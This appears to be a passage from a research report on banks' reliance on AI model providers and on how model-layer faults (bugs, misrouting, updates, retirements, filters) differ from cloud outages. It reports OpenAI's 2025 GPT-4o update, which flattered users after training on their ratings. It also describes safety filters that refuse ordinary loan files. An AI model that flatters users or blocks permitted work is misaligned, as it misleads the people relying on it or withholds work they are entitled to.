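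McKenzie's opinion article *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (2026) argues that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and have no real insight into. Cecchetti and colleagues raise a related concern about indirect exposures, which can run through "clients of clients of clients" and are probably not fully observed. They add that authorities may discover only in a crisis that a service has no substitute. In their report for the ESRB (2025), they rank the difficulty of monitoring AI as the most important feature that could worsen systemic risk, ahead of the small number of providers.

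Fast, uncoordinated AI adoption makes the links harder to trace. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* cites research by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that found 81% of surveyed financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% were at an advanced stage. The article warns of "shadow dependencies" that arise when departments adopt AI on their own and the central risk team doesn't see every supplier. It also reports that members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a discussion group on AI in finance, found concentration particularly at the model and computing levels, where alternatives can be scarce.

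None of these sources counts how many banks depend on a given model through their vendors. The Bank of England's 2024 survey came closer, but firms could name only the model providers they knew about. If vendors often built in the same few models without making this clear, concentration was higher than the survey suggested.

More choice of suppliers would reduce the shared exposure only if banks used different models. In November 2026 the British technology trade association techUK published a paper on how more competition and choice in AI and cloud markets could help financial services grow, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). If ten banks spread themselves over five clouds and all picked the same model, they would be better protected against a cloud outage but not against the model's withdrawal.

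### The ECB's paper of November 2026

In May 2024, the ECB warned about overreliance on a limited number of AI providers, according to *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance* (Chmiel, 2024). Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks, broadly the largest ones, now use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times.

The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, a special feature in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). In the Review's foreword, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić writes that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" adds to the operational risk of companies and public authorities.

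The paper's main point about shared providers is that the same technology can expose institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If one bank uses a provider's AI for credit scoring and another uses it for fraud detection, a supervisor who looked at each use separately could miss that both would stop if the provider failed. A bank can also be exposed through borrowers whose businesses depend on the same providers or are changing because of AI.

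The paper's evidence comes from recent surveys, from banks and investment funds, and from other new research. It includes Eurostat's figures on AI adoption and US survey data showing that companies in information technology, finance and professional services use AI more than manufacturers do. According to the paper, the surveys can't be compared directly because they define AI differently, ask different questions and cover different groups of firms.

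The paper also uses Anthropic's data on how people use its chat service, Claude.ai. Automation, where the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the model, rose from 27% of task-oriented interactions in January 2025 to 39% in August. People who only use the model for help can more easily carry on without it during an outage. But the figures cover one developer's chat service and were over a year old when the paper came out, so they are weak evidence about the software inside European banks.

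The ECB also developed an indicator of companies' exposure to AI-related opportunities and risks, and found that a sizeable share were exposed, mainly in information technology and finance. The indicator can show where AI matters to a business, but not which businesses use the same model. Two banks could score equally high whether one used Claude and the other Mistral, or both used Claude through different vendors. The indicator therefore can't provide the shared fraction for the downtime calculation, or show how many banks would lose access to a model at the same time.

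The paper recommends that authorities collect better data about how firms use AI and oversee critical providers more closely. It also recommends adapting the safeguards that protect markets and the capabilities of supervisors. To measure shared dependence, the data would have to record which model and version each important banking function uses, which company runs the model, and what the fallback is, including for functions supplied through vendors.

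## How can a model fail while the cloud stays up?

Infrastructure problems cause a minority of the serious incidents in Microsoft's AI services. Ranganathan and colleagues traced about 20% of the incidents they studied to infrastructure. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) put the share at about 27% for earlier Microsoft incidents, from June 2020 to February 2024. Wrong settings, software bugs, time-outs and operators' mistakes caused most of the others. Both studies cover only Microsoft and they define their categories differently, but in both, the model often failed for reasons unrelated to chips, networks or storage.

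Whether a second cloud helps depends on how far each kind of fault reaches and on whether the bank notices it.

### Wrong settings, crashes and full machines

Operators change their systems constantly, and some of the changes are wrong. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute 16% of their incidents to the model's configuration. In about four-fifths of those, the headers, which travel with a request and tell the system how to handle it, were missing or wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a simpler mistake, in which engineers doing maintenance set up far fewer copies of a model than the traffic needed. Customers got a slow or failing service even though nothing had broken.

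Operators can often undo a bad change faster than they can repair it. Chen and colleagues found that engineers ended 15% of serious incidents by restoring an earlier version or setting, and only 8% by correcting the code.

The inference engine, which generates the text, caused about 60% of the incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' study. Time-outs made up 40% of these failures, exhausted resources 29% and crashes 12%. A request can time out even though the model finishes the job. In one case, Microsoft's front end timed out on long requests and returned error 408, but the machines behind it completed them. A bank that hit this fault would probably send the loan file again, adding to the load.

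Microsoft's remedy was to stream the answer, sending it piece by piece so the connection never looks idle. One customer's rate of 408 (timeout) errors fell from 2.72% to 0.47% between February and March 2025, when Microsoft introduced such measures.

Capacity can run out for everyone or for one customer. Ranganathan and colleagues describe bursts of traffic that saturated models handling images, and customers then received time-outs and rate-limit errors. Chen and colleagues mention a single user whose resource-heavy request overloaded the service until engineers slowed that user down. A bank can therefore lose capacity because of another customer's work, or have its own work throttled to protect others.

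A firm's own software can make a model failure worse. Pandey and Singh ran 100 programs that all retried a failed request after the same fixed delay. Each wave of retries hit the rate limit again, and a quarter of the requests failed for good, although the original fault had lasted only a moment.

These faults usually produce error codes. The general server error, 500, accounted for 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, and the rate-limit error, 429, for 3%. The bank's software can detect such codes at once, but the operator may need much longer to deal with the cause. In May 2025, a quarter of the incidents took Microsoft about 49 hours or more to mitigate, though customers may have had service for some of that time.

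These faults also tend not to spread. About 96% of the incidents hit a single endpoint, the address where customers send requests for a model. The study covers only Microsoft's platform, but a fault that doesn't spread between Microsoft endpoints is unlikely to appear at AWS.

### Claude's errors on one route at a time

Claude has failed several times while the cloud hosting it stayed up. On 12 May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned errors on Amazon Bedrock in one American region from 8:19 to 10:59 a.m. Pacific time. AWS posted its first notice at 11:14, according to a copy of its status messages, *Bedrock API issues with Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025). A bank that relied on AWS's status page would have learned of the problem almost three hours after it began and 15 minutes after it ended.

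In March 2026, a similar fault affected customers of AssemblyAI, a speech-recognition company that sells access to several developers' models. It gets some of its Claude models from Bedrock. AssemblyAI's *Increase in error rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) attributes the errors, which mainly affected that model, to Bedrock. Three hours later, errors were still occurring, though less often. Models from other providers worked normally, so customers could have switched to one without leaving AssemblyAI.

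On 23 November 2026 the problem was on Anthropic's side, and the company reported errors on requests to Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models. It had a fix in place about 20 minutes after its first notice, but IsAIDownNow's outage tracker recorded 1 hour and 18 minutes before the service looked normal again (*Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists the affected services as its chat site, its own developer interface, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. It does not list Bedrock or Google Cloud, which suggests that customers who used Claude through those clouds were unaffected, though Anthropic may not report on services that other companies run. A bank that bought directly from Anthropic and kept Haiku as a backup for Opus would have had errors from both.

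### Three bugs that made Claude's answers worse

In August 2025, some of Claude's users began to complain that its answers had got worse, though the service was still accepting requests and returning text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published the next month, attributed the problem to three bugs that were active at the same time. Anthropic calls them infrastructure bugs, but they belong to the model layer as defined here because all three were in the software that directs requests to the model or generates its text.

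Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments to the serving software. Anthropic aims for answers of the same quality on all three, but a bug in the software for one kind can spoil the answers on that kind alone.

The longest-lasting bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens, the amount of text it could take in at once. From 5 August, the system sent some ordinary, short requests to the servers set up for this version, and the answers were worse. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its machines, which accidentally misrouted many more short requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went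 to the wrong servers.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind its own interface. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A question in English might get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug is harder to see in the text. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, discards the very unlikely ones, and draws one of the rest at random. Claude is too large for one chip, so the software compares probabilities held on many chips to find the most likely tokens. Anthropic's code calculated these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes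 the software dropped the most likely token altogether.

Anthropic had noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it removed the workaround and deployed new code that it believed fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For some combinations of model settings and batch size (the number of requests processed together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

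Suppose Claude is summarising a loan file and has written "The borrower missed". For the next word, it gives "two" a probability of 97%, "three" 2% and "one" 1%. If the software drops the most likely token, Claude has to choose between "three" and "one". The summary will then give the wrong number of missed payments, and its grammar and style will show no sign of the error.

The customer's access route made a large difference:

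| Bug | Models affected | Anthropic's own interface | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests from 5 August, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% of requests, from 12 August | Less than 0.0004% of requests, 27 August to 16 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September, share not given | None | None |
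| Likeliest token lost | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 26 August to 12 September, share not given | None | None |

A bank that sent 1,000 loan files a day to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's interface could have expected about eight to be misrouted on an ordinary day in mid-August. On Bedrock, it could have expected about two a day at the peak, and on Google Cloud fewer than one every 250 days. A second cloud would have given good protection here, even though it sold the same model, but the bank would first have had to find out that it needed that protection.

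These averages don't show how unevenly the bug affected users. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it was likely to send follow-up requests there too, so some users had repeated problems while their colleagues saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

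Users reported problems from early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell these reports from the usual complaints, and opened an investigation only late in the month. By 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began, it had published dates for the bugs on its status page. The software developer Willison (2025) quoted them in a blog post, *Anthropic status*, and recalled an earlier fault that had affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

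Anthropic's tests missed the bugs. Before a release, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, lets engineers try the system, and deploys the change to a small group of users. The benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss an earlier bad token.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers. A bank would want such limits. Anthropic has no access to customers' text on Bedrock, so it would depend even more on the bank to report a bad summary there.

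The bugs also made each other harder to diagnose, because they produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the traffic, which looked routine. The bug in the shortcut was especially hard to trace because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

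Anthropic reversed the incorrect setting on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. It removed the token-losing code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It couldn't reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4, but removed the code there too. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

The routing fix reached Google Cloud by 16 September and Bedrock later. On 17 September, Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) and linked to the postmortem, in which it wrote that it was still rolling out the fix on Bedrock. A Bedrock customer who read only the status page would have thought the problem was over.

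All these figures come from Anthropic, which gave the shares of requests affected for only one of the three bugs. But Microsoft's records suggest that other providers have such faults too. In 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, the service returned an invalid result without reporting an error. Some of these incidents were caused by hardware, including faulty graphics chips that produced gibberish.

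People often notice such problems before automatic monitoring detects them. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. Part of the difference may be because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The gap may also have narrowed since then. In Ranganathan and colleagues' data from spring 2025, automatic systems caught about 74% of serious incidents.

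Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to develop tests that distinguish working from broken software more reliably. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers. A bank can do something similar by sending the same few loan files through the model every day and comparing the summaries with ones that a loan officer has checked. That would catch a large drop in quality but would probably miss a fault that affects one request in 500.

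### A filter that refuses ordinary work

A safety filter can fail by letting harmful text through or by blocking a harmless request. Chen and colleagues attribute 3.8% of serious incidents to faulty content filters but don't say how many of those incidents involved blocking valid work. Some of these faults were ordinary software bugs. A developer can also tighten a filter on purpose, for example after discovering a new kind of misuse, and block legitimate customers as well.

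Suppose a bank uses a model to summarize 1,000 loan files a day, and a filter normally blocks one of them. After an update, it blocks 20. The bank still gets 98% of its summaries, so the overall figure looks fine. But if most of the blocked files belong to biotechnology and security companies, the desk that lends to them may lose a large share of its summaries.

As with Claude's classifiers, the network may record the refusal as a successful response, so the bank has to count refusals separately, preferably by type of customer, to notice an increase. A cloud's status page is unlikely to help, because the filter is working as its operator configured it.

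Which customers a filter affects depends on which company controls it. If Anthropic tightens its safeguards for a model, customers on its own interface and on Bedrock may get more refusals at the same time, while AWS's abuse checks affect only AWS's customers. A bank that doesn't know which filter blocked its request can send the same file to the same model through another cloud. A refusal there too would point to the developer's safeguards or to the model itself.

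### An update that changes the answers

A developer's deliberate change to a model can also have unintended results. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

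OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each useful-looking alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

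The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small trial group of users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the favourable results over their unease. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the user's message. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. It was shorter than the episodes caused by Claude's bugs only because many people noticed the flattery at once.

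In a bank, the same change might be less obvious. A loan officer might write that a borrower looks sound and ask the model for any weaknesses. A sycophantic model could agree and play down a missed payment. The bank would receive no error code, and the cloud's status page would show no problem.

OpenAI's explanation concerns ChatGPT. A bank that called GPT-4o through Azure and specified the version by its release date would probably have kept the old behaviour. Specifying the version is therefore a good defence against this kind of failure, but only where the bank controls the software that calls the model.

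A firm that buys a finished product usually doesn't. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code again complained of worse answers, and Anthropic found three causes, none of them in the models. One was a lower default amount of reasoning, which Anthropic set on 4 March to make the product faster and reversed on 7 April after users objected. Another was a bug, introduced on 26 March and fixed on 10 April, that made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

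On 16 April Anthropic also told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, none of the three changes affected its interface for developers. A bank's own lending system could therefore have received normal answers from the same version of Claude while the bank's programmers got worse ones from Claude Code.

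Both developers describe their own failures in some detail, which outsiders can rarely do. Pandey and Singh searched the public bug reports of three gateway products and found no case of changed model behaviour documented well enough to include in their catalogue. A bank that suspects a model has changed will usually have trouble proving it.

### Versions that disappear

A bank that stays on one version of a model puts off changes until the developer retires that version. After the retirement date, requests that name the old version fail, so the bank needs to test its instructions on a replacement before then.

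How long a firm has to replace a retired model can depend on where it gets access. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, while AWS promised at least six months for models on Bedrock. Either company may have changed its policy since. If a bank needs three months to approve a new model for lending, six months' notice is enough but 60 days' is not. A second cloud may keep the old version on sale a little longer, but not indefinitely.

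Suppliers plan the retirement of a model, so a bank should look for it in the supplier's notices and lists of model versions rather than on the status page. Retirement is also the easiest of these failures to prevent. The main danger is that nobody at the bank reads the notice, or that the model is inside a vendor's product and the notice goes to the vendor instead.

A model can be withdrawn without useful notice. After the US export-control directive of June 2026, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in every region. The outage tracker Pingoru copied the message in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Other models on AWS, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

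So AWS does sometimes report events in the model layer on its status page. But Pingoru listed this one under Northern Virginia when the message covered all regions, so a bank that had set its alerts only for Frankfurt might have missed it.

### What the customer sees, and how far each failure reaches

The entries on status pages are partly inference, based on the few AWS notices described above and on whether the failure produces errors that a cloud would measure.

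| Mechanism | What the customer sees | Would a cloud's status page show it? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release or setting | Mostly server errors, sometimes invalid text | Probably, if errors are widespread, but perhaps late | Usually the routes run by the operator that made the change |
| Crash or time-out in the serving software | Server errors, time-outs, slow answers | Probably, if errors are widespread, but perhaps late | Usually one route |
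| Exhausted capacity or rate limit | Rate-limit errors, time-outs, slow answers | Perhaps for a general shortage, not for one customer's limit | One customer or one route, but it can spread if customers switch |
| Misrouted requests or corrupted output | Normal responses with worse or garbled text | Unlikely | One or several routes, at very different rates |
| Safety filter refuses ordinary work | Refusals, sometimes in responses marked as successful | Unlikely | Potentially every route for a developer's filter, one cloud for the cloud's own |
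| Changed behaviour after an update | Normal responses with different answers | Unlikely | Products and versions that receive the update |
| Retirement of a version | Advance notice, then errors | Unlikely, because it is planned | Eventually every route, possibly on different dates |
| Withdrawal by the developer or by law | Errors, with little or no notice | Yes, on AWS in June 2026 | Potentially every route at once |

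## What do outage records show?

No public register sorts AI outages into model faults and infrastructure faults. The evidence comes from Microsoft's internal incident files, developers' status pages, and users' complaints to outage trackers. Microsoft's files come closest to separating the two kinds of fault because its engineers recorded causes. Status pages usually give times without a cause, and users can only report that something isn't working.

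### What Microsoft counts as infrastructure

Chen and colleagues began with hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents in Microsoft's database and closely read a much smaller set of severe ones. Company policy kept them from saying how many. Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 incidents from between April and June 2025. In both studies, people sorted the incidents by hand, and those who labelled the same incidents separately nearly always agreed. But the two studies defined their categories differently.

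| Share of severe incidents | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2%: hardware, networks, storage | 20%: also wrong deployment templates and missing computing capacity |
| Settings | 24.5% | 16%, for the model's configuration only |
| Software | 21.5%, code bugs | 60%, the inference engine, including overload |
| Operators' work | 12.7% | 4% |
| Customers' mistakes | 14.1% | No separate category |

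Misconfigured deployment templates, the files that describe how to set up a service's machines, are the largest item in Ranganathan and colleagues' infrastructure category and account for about eight of its 31 incidents. Chen and colleagues would probably have filed those eight under settings, which would lower the infrastructure share from 20% to 15%.

Classifying overload differently can move the figure the other way. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, a follow-up by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues on the same incidents, counts resource exhaustion as an infrastructure failure if machines are faulty, but as an engine failure if they are healthy and overloaded. A customer turned away for lack of chips might reasonably call that an infrastructure failure too. About 27 of the 94 engine incidents involved exhausted resources, and counting them all as infrastructure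 failures would raise infrastructure's share to 37%.

So the same 156 incidents could support a figure as low as 15% or as high as 37%. The drop from 27% in the older study to 20% in the newer one is not evidence that Microsoft's hardware became more reliable.

The newer study may also leave out the worst infrastructure failures. Microsoft ranks incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and all 156 in the study are at level 2 or 2.5. A fault that cut off a whole region would probably rank higher. Ranganathan and colleagues name only Meta's Llama models as examples of language models, so their platform may not be the one that serves GPT to Azure's customers.

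### How long Microsoft's incidents lasted

The median incident took six to eight hours to mitigate, depending on the month, according to the follow-up by Ranganathan and colleagues. The slowest quarter of incidents took at least 32 hours in April 2025 and at least 12 in June.

Chen and colleagues compared incidents in Microsoft's AI services with those in its other cloud services. AI incidents took about 72% longer to mitigate on average (1.12 versus 0.65, in a unit of time Microsoft doesn't disclose). They took longer for every kind of remedy, so the choice of remedy can't fully explain the difference. Microsoft's monitoring of AI services was also less mature, and 11% of the automatic alarms for those services were false, compared with 3.8% for other services.

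Some of these incidents would not have affected a bank that only sends requests to a finished model. Slow or failing service was the main symptom in 49.8% of severe incidents. Another 35.7% were deployment failures, which include failures to train a customer's own variant of a model or put it into service.

In 75 of the 156 newer incidents, the service recovered without engineers changing anything. They applied a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings, in 44, added capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14 and rerouted traffic in seven. Ranganathan and colleagues want Microsoft to automate more of the restarts and rerouting, which work faster than hotfixes. But hotfixes can be very effective. By May 2025, Microsoft's streaming remedy had cut one customer's time-outs to 0.01% of requests.

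Engine faults were much more likely than infrastructure faults to clear up without a repair. Engineers made no change in 55 of the 94 engine incidents, compared with five of the 31 infrastructure incidents. Sixteen of the infrastructure incidents needed a hotfix. Infrastructure faults may therefore have lasted longer on average, but the follow-up attributes long mitigation times to passing errors as well as to hotfixes, because someone still has to confirm that the fault has gone. Neither study reports the hours lost to each cause, so the engine's 60% of incidents could account for much more or much less than 60% of the downtime.

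### What developers post on their status pages

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) collects the outages and incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI posted up to August 2024. The table covers four of the eight services in the paper, and its last two columns are calculated from the paper's totals.

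| Service | Months | Outages | Minutes of outage | Availability, counting every minute | Availability, discounting partial outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer interface | 43 | 104 | 7,891 | 99.58% | 99.82% |
| ChatGPT | 19 | 70 | 5,185 | 99.36% | 99.66% |
| Anthropic's developer interface | 14 | 25 | 1,675 | 99.72% | 99.92% |
| Claude's chat site | 14 | 30 | 3,017 | 99.50% | 99.84% |

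The two availability figures differ because a partial outage, which affects a relatively small fraction of users, counts for less than a major one. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes, and Chu and colleagues apply the same rule to every service. All 25 outages of Anthropic's developer interface were partial, so their 1,675 minutes count as 502. A bank whose requests failed throughout those outages would have lost the full 1,675 minutes of service, more than three times the discounted figure.

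Even two services are hard to rank by reliability. The study concludes that ChatGPT's failures took longer to resolve than Claude's but happened less often. Its outage totals show the opposite, with ChatGPT having 3.7 outages a month that averaged 74 minutes and Claude having 2.1 that averaged 101 minutes. The resolution times come from written incident reports, while the totals come from the calendars on the status pages, and some outages appear in only one of the two.

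Outage records mostly leave out causes. Only 33 of the 542 incident reports, or 6%, include a post-mortem, and about 12% record only that the incident was over. More recent entries are often just as brief. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates across multiple models* (2026) covers 31 minutes on 25 February and gives no cause. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) ends with a notice that all services had recovered, and it gives no cause either.

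Outage records can also understate how long an outage lasted. On 10 April 2024, complaints about ChatGPT began to rise at about 17:30 UTC, but OpenAI's record starts at 17:56, when its staff began to investigate. The official duration of three hours therefore leaves out about the first 26 minutes. Staff took 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the cause and only ten more minutes to put a fix in place.

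AI developers also differ in how many incidents they post on their status pages. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) counted 24 incidents at Anthropic, 14 at OpenAI and none at Google's Gemini or at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. IsDown, which monitors these pages, warns in *OpenAI ChatGPT vs Claude* that a company may report more incidents because it is more open rather than because its service is worse.

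IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) counts 282 hours of Anthropic incidents in February, or 42% of the month. Yet Anthropic reported 99.05% availability for its developer interface over the 90 days to late April, which include all of February. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) converts that figure to about 20 hours of disruption, which Uptime Institute still considers substandard for business software. The 282 hours include minor incidents and may count overlapping ones twice, while the availability figure probably discounts partial outages.

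### What Downdetector's users report

Downdetector is a website where people report that a service isn't working for them. Its owner, Ookla, analysed 3.72 million American reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, AWS and Azure, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). The reports covered the 471 days from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a day as a severe disruption day for a service when reports exceeded ten times that service's daily median.

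The four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. If two services had a bad day on the same date, Ookla counted it twice.

Part of Claude's total comes from the way Ookla set the threshold. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, so about 195 of the 471 days were close to zero. The median is the 236th-lowest day, so it falls among the quietest 15% of the days after mid-July. Suppose the median was 30 reports, and by March 2026 an ordinary day brought 200. Any day with more than 300 would count as a severe disruption, though 300 is only one and a half times the usual number by then.

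Even so, the rise is probably real. The three other services went from at most six severe days to 12, and Claude's status page also listed many incidents in early 2026. But the increase from six to 51 doesn't measure how much less reliable the services became.

ChatGPT shows the opposite effect because it has so many users that its median number of reports is high. A fault must therefore produce a very large number of reports to count as severe. ChatGPT had four of the five worst days for any AI service in the data, including 2 December 2025, with about 68,000 reports, but it had only two severe days in the first quarter of 2026.

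The number of reports depends on both how badly a service fails and how many people use it. A short fault in ChatGPT can produce more reports than a long one in a service with few users. People may also blame the wrong company, reporting the chatbot when the fault is in their office network or in a cloud that an app relies on. News of an outage can prompt reports from people who would otherwise have waited.

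Silent failures barely appear in such data, because people must notice a fault before they can report it. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, most users received normal answers. Downdetector relies on reports from people, so it can miss a failure in a bank's lending system even when every request fails. Ookla used only American reports, so a fault at 8 a.m. in Frankfurt, when it is 2 a.m. in New York, would barely show up.

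### 20 October 2025: the cloud breaks

On 20 October 2025, DynamoDB, an AWS database service on which many other AWS services depend, became unreachable in Northern Virginia. AWS attributed the failure to a bug in the automatic system that maintains DynamoDB's internet addresses. Two processes made conflicting updates to the same record and left it empty, so other software could no longer find the service.

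Engineers restored DynamoDB after about three hours, but AWS customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for much of the day. Some functions that AWS provides worldwide, including changes to login permissions, depend on Northern Virginia, so the effects spread beyond the region. In Britain, Lloyds and Halifax customers had trouble using their banks' services.

The AWS outage did not affect the weights of any AI model, so a bank that lost its connection to Claude through AWS could have switched to Claude on Google Cloud. Nine days later, Azure had an outage in Front Door, the service that directs web traffic to customers' applications. According to Advanced Television, Ookla treats both events as infrastructure failures that users of AI services could quickly notice.

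The AWS failure also shows a difficulty with the Microsoft studies. Chen and colleagues class address failures as network problems, which belong to infrastructure, and software mistakes as code bugs, but the DynamoDB failure was both. Their categories describe the type of fault rather than where it occurred, and a code bug can occur in the cloud's basic services as easily as in the software that runs a model.

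### 3 September 2026: three chatbots fail together

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the afternoon of 3 September 2026, European time. The times below are in UTC and come from the companies, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

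| Service | Errors began | Main disruption ended | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

The Claude and Grok outages may well have shared a cause. They began within seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, apologised to "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. But Anthropic didn't name an outside supplier. Its phrase "infrastructure issue" could also mean a fault in its own systems, since it used the word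 "infrastructure" for the 2025 bugs in its serving software.

The link to OpenAI is much weaker. ChatGPT's errors began 80 minutes after Claude's. Some people on X suggested that users who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A routing error can occur without a surge in traffic, though a surge could have exposed one. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* concludes that the evidence supports overlapping outages rather than a common one. None of the companies appears to have published a post-mortem since then that identifies a shared cause.

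ChatGPT and Claude's chat site were down at the same time for at least 34 minutes on 3 September. Coincidence is a more plausible explanation than it may seem. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day availability of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's chat site. If their failures were independent, they would overlap on average for about 2.8 minutes every 90 days, or about 34 minutes every three years.

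But if those figures came entirely from partial outages, each counted at 30%, the services had errors for more than three times as long as the figures indicate. The expected overlap would then be about 31 minutes in 90 days, and the overlap on 3 September looks ordinary. Outages also tend to follow a weekly pattern, as Chu and colleagues found for OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would overlap more often than calculated here.

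Google's Gemini shows how uncertain the records are. Users complained about it that afternoon, and outside software that calls Gemini also recorded failures, but Google's service history lists no incident. Either people blamed Gemini for other companies' faults, or Google left a real fault out of its history. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, includes Gemini and says the companies confirmed the disruptions, but Google had confirmed nothing. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the database classed the event as a malfunction of AI systems, although a data centre outage had caused at least Grok's disruption.

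Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, warns that switching models helps little when several services fail at once. That was true for chatbot users, but less clearly true for a bank's own software. OpenAI listed problems with ChatGPT and Codex but not with its developer interface, so a lending system that switched from Claude to GPT might have kept working.

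The bank might not have needed a different model, because Claude probably still worked on Amazon Bedrock, which AWS runs on its own machines. Anthropic listed its own interface and products as affected, and CircleID found no report of a major incident at AWS or Azure. If the cause was in Memphis, an infrastructure failure cut off Anthropic's direct customers from Claude while the large clouds kept running.

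### How far the records separate the two layers

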